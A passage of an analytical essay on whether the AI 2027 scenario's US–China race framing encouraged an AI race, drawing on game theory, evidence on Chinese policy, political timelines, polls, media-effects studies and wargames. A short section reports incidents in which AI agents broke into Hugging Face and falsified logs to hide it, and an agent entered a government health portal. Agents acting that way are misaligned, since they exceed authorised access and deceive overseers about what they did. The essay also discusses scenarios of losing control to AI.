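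A hawk who starts from the bigger prize needs much more persuading. With *q* at 70%, the hawk must think the disaster version is about 53% likely before slowing down makes sense, compared with 25% when *q* is zero. So even here, where expecting a race couldn't cause one on its own, that expectation makes a warning less effective.

In these terms, the critics' charge is that the scenario raised *q* by more than the catastrophe it depicts could offset. None of this shows which way real readers moved.

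### What other models add

*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, uses three payoff tables. The first, a prisoner's dilemma, represents the view they oppose. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then lower the payoff for both racing from 2 to 1, arguing that racing raises several separate risks, including nuclear war, misuse and a loss of control.

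In the third table they cut the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, because being first may not bring dominance. They think a country might need to be many steps ahead, and a rival could prevent such a lead by stealing the leading model, sabotaging data centres, or copying, which is easier than advancing the frontier. An intelligence explosion might produce a huge lead, but it would also make it more likely that no human kept control of the winning system.

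*Against racing to AGI* concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but its final numbers show only that racing is not strictly dominant. Slowing down is worth 3 − 3*q* and racing 3 − 2*q*, where *q* is the probability that the rival races. The two are equal if the rival is certain to hold back, and otherwise racing is better. This result follows from the order of the payoffs alone, which the paper says to rely on instead of the exact figures.

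The argument against racing therefore depends on the paper's later steps. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country can influence whether its rival races, and that cooperation brings separate benefits. If those benefits raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4, the payoffs would match those of the assurance game above, and a country could tolerate up to a 50% chance that its rival was racing. They also note that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory, which would move the payoffs towards the disaster version.

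Their point about influence shows the biggest simplification in the toy game, which treats *q* as a fixed fact about the other country. A government's actions can encourage a race far more effectively than a website can. An American crash programme would itself be evidence for Beijing that the United States was racing, and might convince Chinese leaders that there was a prize worth racing for. *Against racing to AGI* calls this a way racing could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

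In a better-known model, *Racing to the precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, development teams each choose how much safety to give up for speed, rather than simply whether to race. Danger tends to rise with the number of teams, the hostility between them, and how much they know about their own and each other's capabilities. Even an accurate scenario could therefore do harm by showing each country how close the other is, although intelligence agencies presumably don't rely on *AI 2027* for that information.

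The toy game also leaves out time. Governments decide month by month and can watch each other, which is why inspections help. In the assurance game, reliable inspection may be enough because it lowers *q*. With the bigger prize, an agreement also needs penalties that make racing alone less attractive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw the same distinction between verification, which gives countries information, and enforcement, which changes their payoffs. They add that enforcement would have to be very strong and that there are few concrete proposals for it.

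A frightened government's third choice is to attack. States have started wars before to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, suggests that ignorance currently gives some protection, since policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction won't fight over it. The same complacency leads them to underestimate the danger of losing control. A persuasive scenario could therefore make officials more careful about developing AI, but also more willing to bomb a rival's AI projects.

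### Whether China was already racing

If China had been racing all along, a high *q* would be correct, and the critics could hardly blame *AI 2027* for it. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who joined Cave in warning about race talk in 2018, has since argued that China wasn't racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes him as saying that the story of China's race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, he says that American companies are racing, while Chinese strategy prioritizes long-term development.

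His co-author on a later paper lays out much of the evidence in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a spring 2026 article in Transformer. China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It focuses on getting AI into different industries, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 does say China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but this is cautious language for something a government regards as decisive. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

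Even the Chinese term for AGI, which translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", suggests something useful in many trades rather than a finishing line. Several prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that ever larger language models will lead to AGI. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, argues that real AGI needs a body and experience of the physical world. A government that followed this advice would fund robots before building the world's biggest data centre.

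Published plans are weak evidence about secret intentions, since a government that wanted to surprise its rivals would be unlikely to announce its plans. Concentrated resources are much harder to hide. According to Transformer, Beijing had made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which any serious state project to build AGI would need. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that neither country shows the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

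Aschenbrenner, a hawk with strong reason to disagree, also treats China as not yet racing. *Situational Awareness* describes what China could do "once the CCP wakes up to AGI", which places the Chinese race in the future. *AI 2027* did the same a year later, in a chapter called "China Wakes Up". Aschenbrenner, the *AI 2027* forecasters and the sceptics therefore agreed that China hadn't yet joined the race, but disagreed about whether it would.

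The American side of the race is also less straightforward than it sounds. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars hoping to reach AGI, but Washington has had no steady policy. Transformer reports that officials under Biden wanted to keep China from reaching AGI first, while several of Trump's advisers rejected the idea that AGI was near and measured victory by how much of the world ran on American technology. The Trump administration allowed Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be a very odd move in a race for lasting dominance. Yet by September 2026 Trump was proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

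### Where the race narrative came from

The belief that China was racing is much older than *AI 2027*. In 2017 China's government announced its aim to lead the world in AI by 2030, and American defence and technology circles took this as a challenge. Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that same year that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up, though one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch, according to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer.

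Companies have since cited China to argue for military contracts and against regulation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares this with earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. Some of the people involved certainly believe what they say, and an interested party can still be right. But officials who get most of their information about the race from companies that benefit from it have a poor basis for estimating *q*.

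The belief also influenced policy well before the scenario appeared. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American concern shifted around 2021 and 2022 from the misuse of advanced AI in general to China in particular. In October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips. Rhodium Group, a research firm, sees a "snowball effect" in which American controls and China's responses escalate each other. It warns that a cornered China will look for leverage, possibly around Taiwan.

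This looks like a slow version of the assurance game. Washington restricted chips partly because it feared that China would race, and the restrictions gave Beijing a reason to build an independent supply. To a suspicious American, that supply then looks like preparation for a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns of this outcome, saying that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold.

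The most direct evidence that American race talk affects Chinese politics is an anecdote in Transformer. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in summer 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, whose first line says the United States is racing for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. One remark doesn't prove much, and it concerned an official document rather than a scenario. But it fits the critics' argument well, because it describes American race talk making restraint harder to defend in China.

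It also suggests that *AI 2027* can do little to change Beijing's estimate of the United States. Chinese officials can read American policy documents and count American data centres, so they learn little from one more story about an American race. Americans trying to judge Chinese intentions have much less evidence, so a vivid story can influence them more. If the scenario has raised *q* anywhere, it has probably done so in Washington.

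### The evidence that China might be racing

The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba alongside Meta among the established companies aiming for superintelligence. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, agrees that China is ahead of the United States in spreading AI through its society, but warns against concluding that China has lost interest in AGI.

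Sceptics usually reply that the money doesn't match the talk. Zhipu raised about $2 billion through private funding and its stock market listing, whereas Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* contrasts American spending on AGI with several other Chinese races, which Kyle Chan, a fellow there, identifies as efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines.

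But low spending on the largest models may reflect a shortage of chips rather than a lack of ambition. In remarks that a debater quoted in IT Brief New Zealand, DeepSeek's chief executive said the company's problem had never been money but bans on advanced chips. Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, makes a similar point in Transformer, saying that betting everything on computing power wouldn't make sense for companies that have less of it.

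This is the best objection to Ó hÉigeartaigh's case. A country that can't race looks much the same from outside as one that doesn't want to. They would behave differently only if chips became plentiful, so China's restraint so far is a poor guide to what it would do then. But the objection is limited, because Beijing could have pooled the chips it already had, as it does in *AI 2027*, and a shortage would be a reason to do so.

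*Against racing to AGI* cited low public investment, mobile researchers and freely downloadable models as signs that no race was under way. All three signs are somewhat doubtful in China's case.

Amadori and colleagues cite a Bank of China commitment of 1 trillion yuan, roughly $140 billion, but a bank can lend that money to chipmakers, robot factories and software firms without anyone trying to build superintelligence. They also cite warnings to Chinese AI leaders about travelling abroad. These look more like arms-race secrecy, though a government might equally be worried about trade secrets or arrests.

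The third sign may soon weaken. DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford collection of expert commentary on Xi Jinping's speech to the World AI Conference, mentions media reports that China may restrict access to some of its open models. If China restricted its best ones, the sceptics would lose one of their easiest arguments.

Xi's speech itself is evidence for the opposite view. He distinguished "inherent" risks of AI from secondary ones, which one commentator takes as a possible sign that he worries about systems behaving unpredictably. In an essay published the day before in the Communist Party's leading theoretical journal, human control included preserving human judgement and power. Western arguments about human control focus on superintelligence and extinction, so the two governments could both endorse "human control" and mean different things by it.

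The evidence suggests that China's government was not racing to build superintelligence up to mid-2026, although some Chinese companies would like to build it. The same evidence is a much weaker guide to 2027 or 2028. If Beijing's choice depends partly on what it expects Washington to do, as in an assurance game, its past behaviour shows only how it responded to its past expectations.

### Checking the scenario's China

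*AI 2027* makes several definite claims about China in mid-2026.

| Claim | What happened by mid-2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing begins to nationalise AI research around one company | Rival companies kept competing, and two had sold shares to the public | Wrong so far |
| More than 80% of new AI chips go to one secure site | No sign that the state was centralising computing power | Wrong so far |
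| China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power | A continuing shortage, but no reliable count | Plausible |
| The leading Chinese company is about six months behind | About seven months, by the AI Futures Project's figure | Close |
| Chinese chips are about three years behind the best | Makers of the most advanced chip-printing machines about ten years behind | Not directly comparable |

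The claim about ownership is the easiest to check. Fortune (2026) reported in April that two start-ups, Zhipu (now better known as Z.ai) and MiniMax, had listed in Hong Kong. MiniMax's revenue rose 159% in 2025 to $79 million, according to its accounts, and 70% of it came from overseas. The smartphone maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan have also launched large models. The industry was therefore becoming more crowded at about the time the state starts merging it in the story.

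China could also be running a secret project, but it could hardly be sending four-fifths of its new chips there. If it were, companies outside the project would struggle to keep producing competitive models, and they have kept producing them. For example, when the American company Cursor released a new coding service, users discovered that it was built on a model from Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up.

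That episode supports the scenario's estimate of a fairly small gap, although Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, says in a clip played on a Brookings podcast that China trails "substantially". Both descriptions can be fair, because a model seven months old is good enough for many products, while a government that expects AI to improve itself quickly might consider seven months an enormous lead.

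The 12% share is harder to check, since it includes smuggled chips that nobody can count properly. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) says that the shortage has become "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Chinese companies still want better chips, but they have reorganised to work without them. One drawback is the engineering time it takes to adapt models to domestic hardware. This is a calmer picture than in *AI 2027*, where the shortage helps push China's leaders to act.

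The figure for chip-printing machines comes from a Chinese trade publication summarised in ETO's *Big wins for Qwen and open-source* (2026), which says that the gap with the Dutch company ASML is narrowing. A country can make decent chips on older machines at higher cost, so a ten-year lag in machines doesn't put its chips ten years behind. But the lag does make China unlikely to escape the shortage soon by itself.

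Together, the results are some evidence against the idea that circumstances force a race. In the story, China's lag and shortage of chips push the General Secretary into the race. The real China was about as far behind and also short of chips, but its leaders responded differently.

The authors can reasonably argue that China's decision to race may only be late. They estimate that events are moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Counting from publication, that would move something due at the start of July 2026 to between about August 2026 and January 2027. Chinese leaders may also react more to a sudden display of what AI can do than to the passage of time. But political decisions needn't be delayed in proportion to technical ones, and if the forecast allows for any length of delay in Beijing, it can't be proved wrong.

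China's leaders had more than a year to respond to *AI 2027*, and to the much louder American race talk around it, without visibly joining a race. This may weaken the critics' case that a widely read story about an inevitable race is enough to start one, though it doesn't rule out a slower effect, or one on American policy. It also suggests that China's leaders still thought *q*, or the size of the prize, was low enough for restraint to be sensible.

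### What Chinese readers saw

*AI 2027* reached China. Duff (2026), in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, examined 61 mainland Chinese sources about four Western essays on advanced AI: *AI 2027*, *Situational Awareness*, "The Adolescence of Technology" by Anthropic head Dario Amodei, and a proposal for deterrence between states. Duff is a British diplomat who did the research on sabbatical as a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

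*AI 2027* was the subject of more than 20 articles, compared with 13 for *Situational Awareness*, and its total Chinese readership was probably over a million. Discussions of it on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, drew nearly 200,000 views. Across all four essays, 85% of the sources reported the content without taking a position on it. State-affiliated outlets published little coverage. The Paper, a state media outlet, covered *AI 2027*, but the major technology and finance sites published far more.

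Many of these articles left out China. Only 43% of the sources on the four essays mentioned competition between the United States and China, nearly always in passing. The figure for *AI 2027* was 60%, still low for a story about a US–China race. AI Era, a WeChat account with millions of followers, published a shortened timeline that omitted every event involving China.

Duff thinks that writers and editors probably made most of these cuts themselves, since the original essays are freely available in China and some outlets discussed the sensitive parts openly. Political caution would explain many of the cuts, and so would writing for readers who are more interested in new technology than in geopolitics. He takes the inconsistent treatment as a sign that the state has no settled line on transformative AI, which fits the other evidence that Beijing didn't regard superintelligence as an urgent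 contest.

The cuts may have made the scenario less likely to encourage a race, so Chinese readers of the shortened version may have received a purer warning than American readers of the original. Readers of the shortened timeline learn that AI might escape human control but not that two countries are competing to build it. In the toy game, this raises *d* and leaves *q* roughly unchanged, which is the best combination for a warning.

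They also received a less useful one, because without the rivalry the story is about careless engineers, and a reader might conclude that China only needs to be more careful than the Americans. The cuts also remove the fictional China's repeated offers of a treaty, so readers don't see their own government proposing a way out.

It isn't known whether any of this reached Chinese decision-makers. Duff cites research by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on how Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers take in foreign debates and pass them on to regulators. The scenario's warning could plausibly reach policymakers this way, but the regulators of commercial AI are not necessarily the people who would order a national project. Officials who handle relations with Washington can read the uncut English version, including the ending in which the American government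 tricks theirs with a decoy treaty.

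## What policymakers and the public did with race scenarios

US Vice President JD Vance has said that he read *AI 2027*. He told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat so in a podcast episode released on 21 May 2025, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025). Six days earlier, the *Times* had published Douthat's conversation with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), which Vance said he hadn't listened to.

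### Vance's answer about a pause

Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. If America paused and China didn't, he said, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Turning to the new Pope, he said he thought the Catholic Church was equipped to give full moral leadership on the changes AI would bring, but the American government was not.

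Vance had read *AI 2027*, yet he was doubtful about a pause because he feared China, like the committee in the story's race ending. Some readers of the story found this discouraging.

Others were pleased that Vance considered the question at all. The US government has treated China as its main rival for more than a decade, and it usually responds to a new technology by trying to get ahead of China. In February 2025, Vance had told a summit in Paris that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry". "I don't know" was a fairly open-minded answer for him.

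The hopeful interpretation seems slightly better, because Vance made his answer depend on what China would do. Someone who thought racing was the best choice whatever China did would have said no. Vance was reasoning like a player in an assurance game who can't tell whether the other side will hold back, and a verified deal would give him that information. But he seems to have taken little from the fictional China's repeated offers of a pause or a treaty, which bear directly on his question.

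Vance was already warning about authoritarian governments' use of AI in his Paris speech, seven weeks before the scenario came out, so it can't have given him his worry about China. His doubts had no visible effect on policy. The day after the podcast's release, the House of Representatives passed a bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. In a radio interview with Glenn Beck, reported in The Blaze's *'Full pedal to the metal'*, Vance said that American dominance in AI is critical for defence and that he doesn't want American soldiers carrying muskets against modern Chinese weapons.

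Vance sounded warier in September 2026. According to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026), he was uneasy about people treating AI as a person and about some of its uses. But a government could share that unease and still race China.

### Policies that came first

Good evidence that a scenario led to a policy would include an official who cites it, a change that came after it, and some reason to think the change wouldn't have happened anyway. Officials seldom cite websites, so a missing citation proves little. The dates are more useful. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects many examples of American officials and companies using the race with China as an argument, and a good number of them predate *AI 2027*.

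| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, tells the Senate that pausing American AI would hand power to adversaries |
| November 2024 | A congressional commission proposes a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI |
| January 2025 | President Trump orders a plan for American "global AI dominance" |
| February 2025 | Vance speaks against heavy regulation in Paris |
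| March 2025 | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic send in their advice on Trump's plan |
| **April 2025** | ***AI 2027* appears** |
| May 2025 | The Senate holds a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", and the House passes the moratorium |
| July 2025 | The White House publishes *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* |

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a new Manhattan Project the first recommendation in its 2024 annual report. Only *Situational Awareness*, published five months earlier, could have influenced the commissioners, because *AI 2027* was still in draft. Aschenbrenner had argued that America must win, which is close to what they recommended. But American officials had already heard the Manhattan Project comparison from Altman in 2017.

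Race thinking also had supporters with much better access to government than Kokotajlo. Transformer names several who appear to have shaped the Biden administration's views: former Google head Eric Schmidt, his Special Competitive Studies Project, and the research organisations CSET and RAND. Both CSET and RAND received money from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. People worried about AI risk may therefore have helped fund the case for slowing China down, years before anyone accused *AI 2027* of encouraging a race.

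Trump ordered the Action Plan ten weeks before *AI 2027* came out, and its stated aim was already American dominance. The finished plan mostly covers building data centres, removing rules and persuading other countries to use American technology, although it also recommends research on understanding and controlling AI systems. Officials could have written it without thinking about superintelligence. It belongs mainly to the older contest over commercial and military advantage that Beall described to Congress.

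Members had different aims at the June 2025 House hearing where Beall testified, titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Despite the title, Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said that nobody should release American or Chinese AI until they knew it was safe.

*AI 2027* has probably had its clearest effect on Congress through Kokotajlo's testimony to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. Senators would have been much less likely to invite him if his scenario hadn't made him well known. The hearing gave him another chance to warn them, but passing a law would take much more than a hearing.

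### Race talk as an argument against rules

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the thinking behind these policies, which is that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead of its rival. This makes sense only if the faster country can keep its lead, rules slow companies down a lot, and the extra speed makes the country safer overall. Abiri thinks all three assumptions are wrong. He notes, for example, that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. A country that scrapped its rules to get ahead might therefore soon lose its lead as well.

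That argument works well against someone who sees AI as an ordinary industry. But a reader who accepts the research multiplier in *AI 2027* will think even a brief lead could be decisive, and would need to hear that the winner probably couldn't control its AI.

Companies have used the Regulation Sacrifice to ask for specific favours. In its advice on the Action Plan, OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that state AI laws could weaken national security. It proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google wanted federal law to override state rules on the most advanced models. Anthropic asked the government to remove obstacles to rapid AI deployment, though it also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess powerful systems quickly.

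All of them wrote before *AI 2027* appeared, and the argument isn't specific to AI. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. This is good evidence for Kokotajlo's claim that, without his scenario, companies would find another excuse for speed.

Abiri sees a similar process in Beijing. In 2023 Chinese regulators dropped a blanket licensing requirement from their draft rules on generative AI, but kept security assessments, mandatory algorithm registration and strict content controls. He admits that outsiders have to infer the government's reasons from its public statements. The change may only have been meant to support a promising industry, and we can learn very little from it about superintelligence.

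His examples show that race talk is common, but not how often it decides the result. Businesses dislike expensive rules whether or not they have a Chinese competitor. Fear of China is a powerful argument in Washington, but the moratorium failed to become law even though its supporters said America would lose the AI race without it.

Abiri, a legal scholar, cites *AI 2027* as a warning in a footnote to his argument for regulation. He uses it to illustrate how theft of a model can wipe out a safety advantage, and how the chances for arms control shrink as a race speeds up.

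### The calls for restraint in 2026

By the summer of 2026, people in the AI industry were calling for it to slow down. In July, AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. In 2023 he had opposed an American pause, arguing that adversaries would benefit. His new proposal partly meets that objection because it asks other companies and countries to hold back too.

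*AI 2027* might have prepared people for these calls. The AI Futures Project was also campaigning directly by then, and in July it published the plan to delay superintelligence that Axios previewed. But the first place to look for a cause is what AI systems had done, which gave politicians good reason to worry even if they had never heard of Kokotajlo. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes how nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal.

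Defenders of *AI 2027* could reply that its readers understood these incidents faster because they had already read about AIs deceiving their makers. That is plausible, and it would count as a warning effect. Demonstrating it would require evidence that officials who had read the scenario reacted differently from similar officials who hadn't.

President Trump was less receptive to the calls for restraint. Shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, he opposed new rules that might slow AI down but said the authorities could step in if necessary, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026), an Arabic-language report on the summit. A few days later, he agreed to talk to China about the risks.

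The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on 25 September, along with a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. The name doesn't show that either government had adopted the ideas in *AI 2027*. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" instead. China calls it an AI dialogue in its version of the announcement.

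Its agenda also draws more on recent events than on fiction. Arab48 reports that before the summit the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had talked about rogue agents and cyberattacks by groups outside government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent breaking into computer systems in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree which were serious enough to pass on.

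None of this limits what either country can build. VOA's experts don't expect the talks to cover broad governance of AI. One of them, the former National Security Council official Chris McGuire, thinks the summit's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can support for now. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and kept building nuclear weapons for decades, and the US and China could likewise run an incident channel without slowing their AI race. Such a channel could still prevent a war over a misunderstanding, and it might build some of the trust a verified deal would need.

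The White House promised another exchange by November, and the Chinese government said it would happen in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published on 11 November by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, does not mention that exchange in its account of Bessent's remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations. Bessent said the two countries had established the dialogue and were setting up the channel. He also said he expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release, which suggests that most of the work was still to come.

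### Polls and experiments

Americans were already cautious about AI before *AI 2027*. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of about 1,000 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, 72% wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. The question didn't mention China, so it didn't measure what people would give up to stay ahead of it.

In the weeks after *AI 2027* was published, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project surveyed more than 3,000 adults for *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025). About 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed AI development, and 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many people evidently want both safety rules and an American lead. Politicians can quote whichever figure suits their policy, but neither figure shows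 what the public would choose if a safety rule meant losing that lead.

An experiment can separate the effect of a message from people's existing beliefs better than a poll can. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran one with 2,000 American adults for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They told everyone that analysts believed a US–China AI arms race was beginning. Some participants then read a short article urging America to stay ahead, some read one about the danger that an arms race would lead to a catastrophic war, and some read one that combined that danger with an appeal to common humanity. A control group read no article. Everyone then said how far they agreed with investing more in military AI and with cooperating with China.

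Most of the articles had little effect on readers' opinions, but the plain warning about war reduced agreement with more military investment by 27%. This is encouraging for Kokotajlo, since *AI 2027* also describes a race already under way and shows how badly it could end. People's answers on investment and cooperation were almost unrelated, so those who wanted to keep up with China were about as likely as others to want to work with it.

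But the experiment didn't test whether talk of a race does harm by itself, because even the control group read that one was beginning. A better test of the critics' claim would leave that sentence out for some participants. The warning was also about war between countries, whereas the deaths in *AI 2027* come from a misaligned AI that no country controls. And people answered straight after reading, so the effect might have disappeared within a week.

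Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the effects of stories about AI risk more directly in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 participants, some people read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. They became more worried about catastrophe, at least briefly, but no less worried about present problems such as bias and misinformation. The experiments did not measure whether people wanted to beat China.

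### Killer robots and *The Day After*

Films have scared people about technology for much longer than scenario forecasts have. In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter used a survey experiment to study American views on fully autonomous weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots". People who had watched more frightening films about armed AI were more opposed to these weapons. Reminding people of such films had the most effect on the keenest viewers. Only the reminder was assigned experimentally. People had chosen for themselves which films to watch, and those who chose frightening films about armed AI may have differed from others in ways that also shaped their views on weapons.

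Opposition to killer robots is also easier to interpret than a response to *AI 2027*. A film that makes people fear a weapon will probably make them want fewer such weapons. A story about a race adds a rival who might get the weapon first, so the same fear could lead readers to support either slowing down or racing.

*The Day After*, an ABC television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, is therefore a closer comparison. Around 100 million Americans watched it on 20 November 1983. Supporters of a nuclear freeze hoped it would turn the country against the arms race, and some conservatives feared it would. Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman surveyed people before and after the broadcast for *The Political Impact of Prime-Time Television* (1985) and found that the film made people think more about nuclear war but did little to change their views on defence policy. Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak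 likewise concluded, in *The Day After: The Impact of a Media Event* (1985), that it had less influence than either side had expected.

These studies may understate the film's effect. Newspapers and schools had discussed it for weeks, so people who didn't watch it had still heard its message, and some viewers had probably reacted before the first interview. Even so, the policy views of the film's 100 million viewers hardly changed, which makes a million visits to the *AI 2027* website much less impressive.

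President Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 10 October and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". He also wrote that America had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. Supporters of the freeze and supporters of new missiles could both have cited that sentence. Like Vance, Reagan took in the warning but kept the policy that the film's admirers blamed for the danger.

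Two months after *The Day After* aired in November 1983, Reagan gave a noticeably more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union, and he later signed a treaty to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles. Historians have his diary and four decades of released documents, but they still can't say how much of the change came from the film. A NATO exercise had also alarmed the Soviet leadership that November, and Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons long before he saw the film. There is little reason to expect a firmer answer about *AI 2027*'s influence after eighteen months.

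### What happens when people play the race

Role-play is another way to study a race, because players have to make decisions rather than answer questions about them. In Intelligence Rising, a game academics have been developing since 2019, players act as government leaders and company executives while AI advances. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years.

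Players in the games usually raced. According to a passage quoted in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), technology firms generally ended up in a race, "emphasizing safety to governments but often deprioritizing it internally". Players also tried to gather as many researchers and as much data and computing power as they could. Disrupting the chip supply slowed AI without stopping it, and made the world less stable. But players repeatedly made international agreements, even if these didn't always hold. They were somewhat more cooperative than the humans in *AI 2027*, who never manage to agree on a halt.

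Facilitators' observations of these patterns can't be used to estimate the probability of a real race. The rules also determine much of what happens in the game. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The players learned of this effect from the moderator, so running the game 43 times wouldn't make it any more certain, though a real export ban may well have the same effect.

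The exercises behind *AI 2027* have the same problem. The AI Futures Project doesn't report how many of them ended in a race, or whether players given a different starting point would have behaved differently. People who join an exercise about an AI race have usually already heard that one is under way. If they race because they think real leaders would, and the authors then write a race partly because the players did, the scenario repeats an expectation the players already had. The expectation may still be right, but the exercises aren't independent evidence for it.

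The outcomes of two of the project's later games depended heavily on the starting assumptions. In one, the designers made the American president much more competent, and more worried about AI, than they expect a real one to be. The United States led an international pause and humanity won easily. When China had the wise and worried government instead, the AIs won easily. The Chinese team had less computing power to bargain with, and even Brazil, an economic partner, wouldn't support its proposal because it was afraid to oppose the United States. One participant said afterwards that China had nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and wasn't worried.

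Two games are far too few for a reliable comparison, especially as the person playing the AI draws its goals from a range that includes good and bad ones. In these games, the outcome depended heavily on whether the leading country wanted a deal, which may be worth examining further. The second game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China very little time. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly and wanted to run another game in which it pushed for a deal early.

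## The authors' second scenario: a US–China deal

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, an American president wants a deal with China, and in 2029 the two countries agree to slow AI development together. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group announced the scenario on 9 July 2026 as "the least bad plan we currently know of".

Larsen started the project and had the final say on its content, according to Timewell's summary of the credits, though journalists tend to present the scenario as Kokotajlo's work. Kokotajlo contributed many of the core ideas and wrote a large share of the story. Scott Alexander also wrote some of it, but the team left his name off, partly so that he could discuss it more freely.

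### Testing a policy by writing it out

The team used the scenario to test its own advice, using a method it calls scenario scrutiny. Someone who favours a policy tries to write a detailed, believable story in which the policy succeeds. The team thinks most AI proposals would do badly in this test, because the writer would get stuck or discover side effects that supporters hadn't mentioned. For example, a supporter of a two-year US pause would have to decide what China does in the third month, who visits the data centres, and what happens on the day the pause ends.

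Scenario scrutiny assumes that a policy is adopted and examines what would follow, but a forecaster also has to estimate whether anyone will adopt it. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America makes only good choices in the story because the authors decided it would, while other countries pursue their own interests and try to thwart America when that benefits them. The deal is therefore a recommendation, and only its consequences are predictions. The authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

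This method can expose a gap in a plan, but it can't show that a government would choose the plan. The authors are also judging their own work, and a story without contradictions can still be very unlikely. They assume a wise American government, which removes the obstacle that blocks most of the possible deals in *AI 2027*.

### Why the two countries sign

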